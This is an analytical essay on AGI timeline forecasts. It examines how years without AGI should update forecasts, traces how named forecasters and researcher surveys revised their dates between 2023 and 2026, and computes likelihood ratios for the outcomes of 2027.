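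Some people who count computing power should give the next tenfold increase a higher chance of producing AGI each time one fails. Davidson describes a forecaster who is sure that AGI needs at least 10^21 operations, about what a human brain performs in two weeks, and 80% sure that it needs no more than 10^41, a rough estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Spreading that 80% evenly over the 20 tenfold increases in this range gives each a 4% chance. The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, which rules out the first 5.7 increases. The chance for the next one therefore rises to 5.2%, just as finding a drawer empty in Falk and colleagues' desk raises the chance for the next drawer.

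At fivefold growth, this forecaster would give the next year a 3.6% chance of AGI and, if AGI didn't arrive, the year after a 3.8% chance. So the forecaster has to choose a distribution as well as a unit. Davidson's formula can't represent a belief that some known amount of computing power will very probably be enough for AGI, and he recommends a different distribution for anyone who believes that.

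### Davidson's estimates and what has happened since

In 2021, Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 as follows. The low column combines cautious choices for several inputs, and the high column combines bold ones.

| Trial definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
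| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For his central combined estimate, he first gave a 30% weight to each definition and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusted these weights because AGI had not been built by 2020. He estimated a 20% probability of AGI by 2100.

He thought that the failures so far mainly ruled out very confident short timelines. They tended to keep the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 15%, but didn't justify an estimate much below 5%. Anyone who put it at 1% had to believe that AGI would have looked extremely hard even in 1956.

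Since then, computing power has grown much faster than he assumed. In his central case, the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036 and the price of computation would fall 100-fold, which together imply about 22,000 times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Grok 4, released in 2025, had already used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3. At fivefold annual growth, training runs would reach his 2036 level a little over a year and a half after Grok 4. Company budgets have also grown sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that covers all the company's activities, not a single training run. Growth may slow after about 2027, partly because training runs may reach the longest duration that makes economic sense, as Epoch AI expects.

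The five years to the end of 2025 also passed without AGI. Davidson had calculated in advance that this would lower his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that drop probably comes from having less time before a fixed deadline. With calendar-year trials, the chance falls from 4.2% to 2.9%. It would still have fallen to 2.9% if the forecaster had learned nothing about AGI's difficulty from the five failures, a difference of only 0.04 percentage points.

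The 4.6% also relies on the 2021 forecasts of computing power, which have proved too low. Faster growth means that more trials have already failed, but also that more will take place before 2036. The second effect is usually larger because each failure lowers the chance per trial so little.

Passing an expected threshold needn't change the forecast much either. In one version of his calculation, Davidson assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run used 10^24 operations, his estimate of how many a human brain performs in its first 30 years. Training Grok 4 took 500 times that. But Davidson counted percentage increases from the tiny amount of computation that a dollar bought in 1956. The factor of 500 is small next to the earlier growth, so it lowered the probability of no AGI only from 50% to about 47%.

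### Progress that the method ignores

Many people would object that a forecaster has better evidence than a list of failures. AI systems have improved a great deal, and a year in which they come much closer to AGI counts as a failure just like a year in which research stalls. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since companies introduced reasoning models, but the person in isolation would not know this.

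Davidson accepts this, and said in 2021 that his near-term estimates were too high because the AI systems of the time were so far from AGI. Five years later, someone who has watched AI improve may use the same objection to argue that his estimates are too low. Davidson replies that the result is only a starting point, which forecasters should update on the state of AI, expert surveys, economic trends and estimates of how much computing power AGI needs. The more reliable such evidence is, the less the starting point matters. He notes that nobody needs a forecast of this kind for the next iPhone if Apple has already announced the release date.

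This seems a fair reply, but it means the forecast depends mostly on the other evidence. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027. Counting calendar years gives a starting probability of 1/370, so what this person knows about AI would have to multiply the odds by 41. If they count computing power instead and start from 1.4%, that knowledge only has to multiply the odds by about 8. Both factors are far larger than any likelihood ratio that a few more years without AGI could provide.

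Another objection is that researchers probably have to solve several problems before they can build AGI, so trials aren't independent attempts at the whole problem. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The yearly chance then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines. If the first-trial probability is set to its central value and the chance of AGI in the first century is held fixed, requiring two achievements raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The estimates stay close because the person in isolation doesn't know how many achievements remain, and there may be only one left.

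Knowing how many problems must still be solved to reach AGI would change the estimate much more than another year without AGI does. When Davidson applied Laplace's rule to each remaining problem separately, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% with one left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. These figures assume that solving one problem gives no evidence about how hard the others are, which he considers unrealistic. In this calculation, learning that two problems remain instead of one cuts the estimate by a factor of five, while another year without success lowers the next year's chance only from 1/66 to 1/67.

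## How forecasts moved between 2023 and 2026

Davidson imagines a person in isolation who knows only that AGI has not arrived. Real forecasters also see what AI can do, and several have published dated forecasts more than once, so we can estimate how much of each change in their forecasts came from the passing of time and how much from everything else.

### The 2023 dialogue, three years on

In November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave Habryka their median estimates of how long it would take to develop AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. No such AI existed three years later.

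The table converts each median to a constant hazard. The last column applies to a judge who initially trusted all three equally and kept using their original forecasts.

| Forecaster | Median in November 2023 | Probability of three years without such an AI | Judge's trust after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 59% | 25% |
| Cotra | 13 years | 85% | 36% |
| Erdil | 40 years | 95% | 40% |

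The years without AGI favour Erdil's forecast over Kokotajlo's by 1.6 to 1, although their median timelines differed by a factor of ten. The same evidence favours Cotra's forecast over Kokotajlo's by 1.4 to 1, and Erdil's over Cotra's by only 1.1 to 1.

Habryka also published the three forecasters' probability curves, but warned that they were very rough, especially in the tails, and the first three years are in the early tail for both Cotra and Erdil. The chances of AGI by 2027 that all three gave at the end of the dialogue are a better check. Kokotajlo said 50%, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. A constant hazard matched to each forecaster's stated median gives 50%, 19% and 7% over four years, which is surprisingly close.

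"By 2027" could also mean before 2027 begins. The three percentages would then cover roughly the period that has just passed, and the ratio between Erdil and Kokotajlo would be 0.94/0.50, or 1.9. If instead Kokotajlo's hazard was rising and Erdil's was falling, the ratio is about 1.2. In each of these cases, three years without AGI favor Erdil's forecast over Kokotajlo's by less than 2:1.

With constant hazard rates, the passage of time without AGI would by itself have moved the three medians to November 2030, November 2039 and November 2066. Instead, Cotra and Erdil both moved their dates earlier within a year and a half of the dialogue.

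### What they said would change their minds

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil used a six-step scenario of Kokotajlo's to say in advance how much progress would change their forecasts. In the first three steps, companies release a bigger model than GPT-4, train it to work as an agent, and then release an even bigger model. After the third step, Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by 2027 would rise to 70%, Cotra's to 50% and Erdil's to 15%.

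By the end of the fourth, in which AI roughly doubles researchers' productivity, Kokotajlo's odds had grown 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's almost 7-fold. All three therefore expected two years of fast progress to shift their forecasts much more than a few years without AGI could.

Kokotajlo later judged that events had reached roughly the fourth step, a few months behind the scenario. He had said that he would then be 90% sure of AGI by 2027, but he never got close to that. In August 2026 he still gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is a lower bar than AGI, met when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The delay explains some of the gap, since it left less time before the deadline. The steps were also vague, and one participant had warned that it would be hard to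 say whether they had happened. It is probably also hard to predict how you will react to evidence you haven't seen.

Kokotajlo and Erdil later came up with a more practical test over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine learning experiments that he couldn't run without engineers. They each predicted when AI assistants would be able to replace the engineers on most of these experiments. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within 4 years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it didn't.

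Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil put a number on "probably". If both meant 70%, and Erdil's remaining 30% is spread over the 15 years at a constant hazard rate, then four years without such assistants would favour Erdil by 3 to 1, and their arrival within that time would favour Kokotajlo by almost 8 to 1. Four years without AGI would favour Erdil by only 1.9 to 1. The dinner test is stronger because Kokotajlo was more confident about it than about AGI.

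### Why Erdil and Cotra moved earlier

By early 2025 Erdil had cut his median from 40 years to 30, mainly because of AI companies' revenue, which moved the date from 2063 to about 2055. In the dialogue he had pictured individual AI companies earning about $30 billion a year after ten years. When he spoke to Barnett, OpenAI was forecasting $100 billion for 2029, and he no longer found that implausible. Revenue then grew faster still. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year by September 2026, less than three years after the dialogue, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

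Erdil had also guessed that AI might take five years to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but by early 2025 it looked likely to take less than two. He gave this far less weight. He told Barnett that mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy, and that automating mathematics alone wouldn't speed up scientific progress much because science has so many other bottlenecks.

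He thought most jobs depend on more ordinary skills, such as carrying out a long plan and adapting it when something goes wrong. He saw AI improving at those skills at about the rate he had expected. His example was Anthropic's model Claude, which had been trained on many guides to an old Pokémon game but still needed about 72 hours to get out of an early cave. This is why he shortened his timeline by a quarter and not by half or more.

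Cotra's forecast moved further, for a different reason. Around the time of the dialogue, she launched a programme to fund tests of AI agents, using tasks that take human experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to master these tests in two to three years. In January 2025 they seemed on course to master them in 12 to 18 months, and people she knew were finding the same agents useful.

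Cotra said that her timelines were now close to those of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, but didn't state a new median. Greenblatt put himself at the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's 2023 views. Their medians then were 13 and 4 years, which have a geometric mean of about 7, so Cotra's median had probably dropped to around 7 years.

She had expected that by then there would be an AI assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, but nobody had made one. She said her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's if she had got the assistant as well as the fast test results. Its absence was evidence for her because she had expected it by then, but it was hardly evidence for Kokotajlo, who had written in 2021 that useful AI assistants would appear around the start of 2026.

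### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, have the longest public forecasting records. The table's forecasts up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026). AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the older forecasts used looser definitions.

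| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 in July |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
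| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's biggest change came in 2020, when his median moved about 20 years earlier in less than a year. The exact size is uncertain because the AI Futures Project estimated his earlier median from a 40% chance by 2040, and the later one was for a "point of no return", which may come before AGI. Whatever the exact size, the passage of time without AGI explains none of the change.

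Kokotajlo's median then stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. With a rising hazard, it could have stayed there without any other news, because two years of waiting would have moved it by only a few weeks. With a constant hazard, waiting would have made the date two years later, so other news must have made it earlier by the same amount. Kokotajlo said in January 2025 that he had seen news in both directions. AI agents had done better on tests than he had expected, but companies had been slower to release big new models.

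In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028. The passage of time can't be the main reason, since only a month had passed since his previous forecast. He named only years, so the actual change may have been much smaller than a year. He credited an argument that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing. They first estimated when AI would master the existing tests of AI research skill, and then how much longer it would take to build AI that could do the actual research. Kokotajlo suspected that he found this convincing because companies were getting less out of simply training bigger models.

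He moved his median again during 2025, to the end of 2029 in August and to around 2030 in November. He said that events were unfolding somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. That scenario was based on the year he thought most likely for AGI, but his median was already 2028 when he published it.

Lifland's reasons are more mixed. In 2022 he moved his forecast ten years earlier because he had badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In 2024 he moved it earlier again, partly because he was spending time with people who had short timelines, and partly because early versions of his forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected. In July 2025 he moved it two years later, after correcting errors in that model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November 2025 he moved it to 2035 because of early results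 from a new model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both reversed direction in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. Their medians for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved by a similar amount. They had thought that the length of coding task AI could complete, as measured by METR, was doubling every 5.5 months. After results from new models and a revised set of tasks, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would have to complete with 80% reliability, from three years of a person's work to one.

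The forecasts moved a little earlier again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder as November 2027 and Lifland's as January 2030. The two differ far more about how late it could arrive, with Kokotajlo 90% sure of an automated coder by April 2030 and Lifland only by October 2070. The update puts the pace of events at 70% to 90% of that in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in the spring.

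### Surveys of AI researchers

A few well-known forecasters may not be typical, but the largest surveys show a similar change on a different timescale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of 738 researchers in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. The main question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

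The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the first survey and by 2047 in the second. The date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. A separate group answered a similar question about the automation of every occupation, and their median moved from 2164 to 2116.

Waiting alone should have moved the median slightly later. The 2022 respondents gave a 10% chance for the first seven years, or about 1.5% a year. By the percentile rule, fifteen months without such machines should have moved their median to roughly the 51st percentile of the old forecast, about a year later than the old median, but it moved thirteen years earlier. The obvious explanation is that the second survey followed the release of ChatGPT and a year of rapid progress, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

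The wording of the question affects the forecasts more than the year of the survey does. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for certain years put it 34 years away. The wording can't explain the thirteen-year shift, because both surveys used both versions, and even 34 years is shorter than the combined figure from 2022. The 2023 survey also covered six venues instead of two, but respondents from the four new venues gave answers similar to the others'.

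The headline date also depends on how the answers are combined. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) merges the questions about tasks and occupations and takes the median respondent at each point, which gives 2073. He also shows that a quarter of the researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. If 2048 ends without full automation, the likelihood ratio favouring a 1% forecast over a 60% forecast will be only 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5 to 1, after 25 years.

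Grace and colleagues compared their 2022 survey with one from 2016 and found that the median date had barely moved, from 2061 to 2060. With a constant hazard, six years without AGI would by themselves have moved it to 2067. Either the respondents' forecasts implied something closer to a rising hazard, or six years of progress had cancelled the effect of waiting.

Survey averages can also change because different people respond. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the same panel's answers to one question, given about nine months apart. The 264 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'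 from 7.50 to 7.89, though about three-quarters of the panel moved by less than a point. The question is about AI's impact, not the date of AGI. Still, 2040 was nine months closer and AGI had not arrived, which should have lowered the ratings slightly if it had any effect.

Forecasters who have published at least two AGI forecasts have also changed direction together. Most moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 several moved later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus forecasting community. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who revised a forecast moved it earlier. The group is small, its members define AGI differently, and people may be more likely to publish a forecast after changing their minds. Still, AGI didn't arrive in any of these periods, so time passing without it can't explain why the forecasts moved earlier,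 then later, then earlier again.

### How much of each change waiting explains

With a constant hazard, the median date moves later by exactly the time that has passed without AGI. The table subtracts this shift from the published change in each forecast above, leaving the part that needs another explanation, in years. For Kokotajlo and Lifland, it treats a date given only as a year as the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does.

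| Forecast and period | Change in median date | Effect of waiting | Left for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, November 2023 to spring 2025 | 8.5 earlier | 1.5 later | 10 earlier |
| Cotra, November 2023 to January 2025 | about 5 earlier | 1 later | about 6 earlier |
| Kokotajlo, November 2023 to January 2025 | none | 1 later | 1 earlier |
| Kokotajlo, January 2025 to January 2026 | 3.5 later | 1 later | 2.5 later |
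| Kokotajlo, January to April 2026 | 1.5 earlier | 0.2 later | 1.7 earlier |
| Lifland, January 2024 to April 2025 | 7 earlier | 1 later | 8 earlier |
| Lifland, April 2025 to January 2026 | 3.5 later | 0.8 later | 2.7 later |
| AI researchers, 2016 to 2022 | 1 earlier | 6 later | 7 earlier |
| AI researchers, 2022 to 2023 | 13 earlier | 1 later | 14 earlier |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard would double the effect of waiting, and a rising one would cut it to a few weeks. Waiting can help explain only forecasts that moved later, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's did in 2025. It explains less than a third of Kokotajlo's move if the hazard is constant and a little over half if it is falling. For Lifland's move, the shares are about a fifth and a little under half.

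Greenblatt's forecast for the full automation of AI research allows a more direct estimate of the effect of waiting, because he gave probabilities for fixed dates. In his 2025 update for Redwood Research, he lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. About seven and a half months of 2025 had passed. If he had spread the original 25% evenly over its four years, ruling out those months would have lowered the two figures to 22% and 48%. So waiting explains at most 3 of the 10 points and 2 of the 5. It probably explains much less, because anyone who expects AI research to be automated gradually will put very little probability on the first few months.

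He said he had moved his dates later because progress in 2025, though roughly 50% faster than the historical average, was much slower than a pace he had thought quite possible. For AI to automate research by 2029, he thought it would probably have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That would require the length of task it could manage to double every 96 days. It had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, and he expected it to double about every 170 days from then on.

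The last column of the table reflects more than observed progress. Lifland also corrected his model and listened to his friends, and Kokotajlo accepted a new argument. But Erdil and Cotra gave observed progress as their main reason, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland in April 2026. In 2025, when they moved their forecasts to later dates, it was at least partly because progress was slower than they had thought possible.

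Todd's scoring of forecasts helps explain why so many dates moved earlier in 2026. In 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. He adds that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

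A METR report in November 2026 moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any year of waiting could have. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The evidence would therefore favor a rival model that had put the chance at 40% by more than 10 to 1. By contrast, assuming a constant hazard and Kokotajlo's August median, three months without a superhuman AI researcher could count against his forecast by at most 1.07 to 1. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high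 as 3, and at the low end the evidence would be much weaker. The group nevertheless moved its forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, and named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

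## What a 2027 without AGI would show

A year without AGI is usually weak evidence because most forecasters give AGI a small chance of arriving in any single year. But in the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expects a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The panel's superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

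These appear to be the most recent dates from both groups. LEAP's later surveys covered other subjects, including AI's risks and then its benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### The panel's chance for 2027

The panel gave no figure for 2027, but we can estimate one. The panel put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, and the chance of AGI by 2039, if it comes this century, at 25%. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance by 2039. The same method gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the panel's overall median is around 2057. Its 2050 median is earlier because it assumes AGI arrives before 2100.

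The first 20 percentage points of probability cover the period from the survey to the end of 2039, about 13.6 years, so they average 1.5 points a year. The average is 1.8 points a year from then until 2050, and 1.3 from 2050 to 2065. The distribution therefore puts the probability at roughly 1% to 2% a year for the next four decades.

The chance of AGI in 2027 depends on the shape of the distribution. It is 1.6% if the hazard is constant until 2039, 1.8% if the hazard falls, and under 0.1% if it rises, because almost all of the 20 percentage points then lie in the 2030s. The calculations below use 1.5%.

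Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the median panelist on one question may not be the median panelist on another. On a panel of three, for example, one panelist might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The second might say 80% and 10%, and the third 95% and 50%. The median answers are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2039 are 12.5%, 8% and 47.5%, which have a median of 12.5% and an average of 23%.

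### The evidence from one year

If 2027 ends without AGI, the likelihood ratio in favour of the panel is 1.5 (0.985/0.65) against a forecast of 35% and 2.8 (0.985/0.35) against a forecast of 65%. A judge who began the year at 50:50 between the panel and the other forecast would end it with 60% on the panel in the first case and 74% in the second.

Getting that much evidence from the short and long forecasters with constant hazards would take roughly four to nine years. It is still not much, since even 2.8:1 falls just short of the 3:1 at which Kass and Raftery's labels begin.

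Uncertainty about the panel's figure hardly matters here. If the panel's chance for 2027 were 10%, perhaps because its members had changed their minds since the spring, the ratios would be 1.4 and 2.6. If it were zero, they would be 1.5 and 2.9. Those are the highest possible values, because the short forecast determines the maximum ratio for any single year.

If TED-AI does arrive in 2027, the ratio in favour of the AI Futures Project depends heavily on the panel's figure. At 1.5%, the ratio would be between 23:1 and 43:1, and the judge would end up at least 96% confident in the project's forecast. At 10%, the ratio would be only 3.5:1 to 6.5:1.

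The 35% to 65% range probably reflects differences between the AI Futures Project's members. If so, a year without TED-AI would favour a member who said 35% over one who said 65% by 1.9:1. It would favour the panel over the member who said 35% by less than that.

A 2027 without TED-AI would also favour Kokotajlo's earlier forecast over his new one. In early 2026 he put about 18% on dates before 2028. Removing the months that had passed by November leaves about 12%. If his figure is now 50%, the year would favour the old forecast by about 1.8:1, nearly as much as it would favour the panel.

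Many people will probably judge the AI Futures Project by the title of its best-known work instead. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median. A 2027 without AGI therefore counts less than 2:1 against the forecasts they held at publication. The November 2026 forecast gives AGI in 2027 a higher probability than *AI 2027* did, at least for members near the top of the range.

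A judge may also have reasons not to start at 50:50. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. A judge who started at 2:1 in favour of short timelines because of this record would be about undecided after a 2027 without AGI, if the short-timelines forecast had been a 50% chance of AGI by then.

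Todd adds that events company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. By the same ratio, an event forecast in November 2026 for the end of 2027 would arrive between the end of 2027 and spring 2030. This is only a loose guide, because the AI Futures Project doesn't run an AI company and Todd's rule comes from smaller advances than AGI. But it shows why someone could reasonably think, after a 2027 without AGI, that the project's forecast was still closer to the truth than the panel's.

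A 2027 without TED-AI should move the members' own dates a long way. By the percentile rule, someone who had put 50% on dates before 2028 would move their median to their old 75th percentile. If they had put 25% on 2028 to 2030 and 25% on later dates, their median would move from the end of 2027 to the end of 2030. The size of the move depends on how they had spread their probability over the years after 2027.

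### If AI takes over AI research but not other work

The AI Futures Project forecasts other milestones for 2027 besides TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues say that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will "likely" arrive that year.

They reached this view partly by comparing several simple models. Extending the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line puts SAR in July or September 2027. Extending a company's reports of the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also ran their main model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. In half of those, SAR arrives by February 2027.

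A judge can therefore learn something before the year ends. If SAR has not arrived by the start of March, that is evidence of about 2:1 against the February model, relative to a model that gave SAR almost no chance of arriving by then. It is hardly any evidence against the mid-2028 model.

The group expects SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because automated researchers could build better AI. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that many people with long timelines dispute this step. They think outside factors, such as the need to collect data in other fields, will hold up progress beyond AI research. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so Tadepalli argues that it shouldn't change their minds.

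If Tadepalli's concern is right, 2027 might end with SAR but without TED-AI. The table shows what a judge should conclude in that case. It uses 70% for SAR, as a reading of "likely", and 50% for TED-AI. The panel wasn't asked about SAR, so the third column describes a hypothetical person who gives SAR 5% and, like the panel, gives AGI 1.5%.

| Outcome by the end of 2027 | AI Futures Project | Person with long timelines | Likelihood ratio |
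|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 95% | 3.2:1 for long timelines |
| SAR but not TED-AI | 20% | 3.5% | 5.7:1 for the AI Futures Project |
| TED-AI | 50% | 1.5% | 33:1 for the AI Futures Project |

On these numbers, a year without AGI could be good evidence *for* the AI Futures Project's forecast, if AI has taken over AI research by then. Someone who records only that AGI didn't arrive combines the first two rows and gets 2:1 for long timelines. That ratio favors the wrong side if AI has taken over AI research, and is too weak if it hasn't.

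The result changes for someone who expects the hold-up Tadepalli describes. If they give SAR a 40% chance and AGI 1.5%, they give SAR without TED-AI a 38.5% chance. That outcome would favour their forecast over the AI Futures Project's by 1.9:1, but only if they had said before the year began that SAR was fairly likely.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50% "but not so far under". He would find it surprising, though not shocking, if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. If he means 40% and the AI Futures Project means 70%, a 2027 without SAR would favour his forecast over theirs by 2:1. If 2028 then also passed without SAR or a slowdown, that would count more heavily against his own forecast than 2027 had.

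### Forecasts with a deadline

Some forecasts for 2027 come due sooner. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among other things. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, proposes a way to test this. The prediction is clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of three things:

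- carry out AI research with virtually no human help
- do almost all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Anthropic didn't state a probability, so the author assumes about 50%. The author's own figure was 6%. If the prediction fails, the ratio in the author's favour will be 0.94/0.50, or 1.9. Redwood Research also argues that one failure shouldn't change anyone's mind very much, because a well-calibrated forecast of 50% is often wrong. The author still thinks that people who made the prediction should admit it if it fails.

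Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much riskier claim in February 2025. He wrote that AI would be comparable to a country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". "Possibly" is too vague to score, but "almost certainly" leaves very little probability for dates after 2030, so reaching the end of that year without such AI would be strong evidence against his forecast.

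The next table compares this claim with the panel's forecast of about a 94% chance of no AGI from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. The comparison assumes that Amodei's percentage applies to the same four years.

| Meaning of "almost certainly" | Ratio in the panel's favour if 2030 ends without AGI | Trust in the panel, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9:1 | 90% |
| 95% | 19:1 | 95% |
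| 99% | 94:1 | 99% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how confident the forecast was, not on its date. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If "expects" means a 60% probability, reaching 2030 without superintelligence would count only 2.4:1 against him.

Most of the evidence against a deadline forecast comes at the end. If Amodei's claim means a 95% chance of AGI, spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, then 2027 without AGI favours the panel by only 1.3:1, 2028 by 1.4:1 and 2029 by 1.8:1. If AGI had not arrived before 2030, the forecast would imply an 83% chance of it that year, so 2030 without AGI would favour the panel by 5.7:1.

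In 2025 Amodei changed his forecast to later dates, so this deadline tests what he wrote that February, not necessarily what he thinks now. A judge can still score a forecast that was withdrawn before its deadline, but should score the new one separately.

### When people disagree about whether AGI has arrived

So far we have assumed that the judge knows at the end of the year whether AGI has arrived. In practice this may be hard to tell, partly because the two groups forecast different things.

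The AI Futures Project's forecast is about what an AI can do, even if only its developer has access to it. LEAP's AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks involved. More than half of the panelists must also agree that it exists. The skill required is lower than for TED-AI, but the other conditions could delay LEAP's date by years.

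Both forecasts could therefore prove accurate. If a company built TED-AI in October 2027 and kept it for its own research, the AI Futures Project would be right. The panel might not agree that AGI existed until 2029, which would be consistent with its low probability for 2027.

If the panel's members expect agreement to come two years after the capability, their chance of the capability existing by the end of 2027 is the same as their chance of agreement by the end of 2029, about 6%. If nothing arrives by the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio favouring the panel over a 50% forecast would drop only from 2.0 to 1.9. If TED-AI does arrive, the ratio favouring the AI Futures Project would drop from 33:1 to about 8:1.

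The judge might also fail to notice an arrival. Redwood Research warns that a verdict from public evidence could come late if companies don't release their most powerful systems quickly. Let u be the chance that an arrival goes unrecognised. A forecaster who gives AGI a chance p then gives a chance of only (1 - u)p to the judge *seeing* it arrive, so the ratio becomes

(1 - (1 - u) × p_long) / (1 - (1 - u) × p_short)

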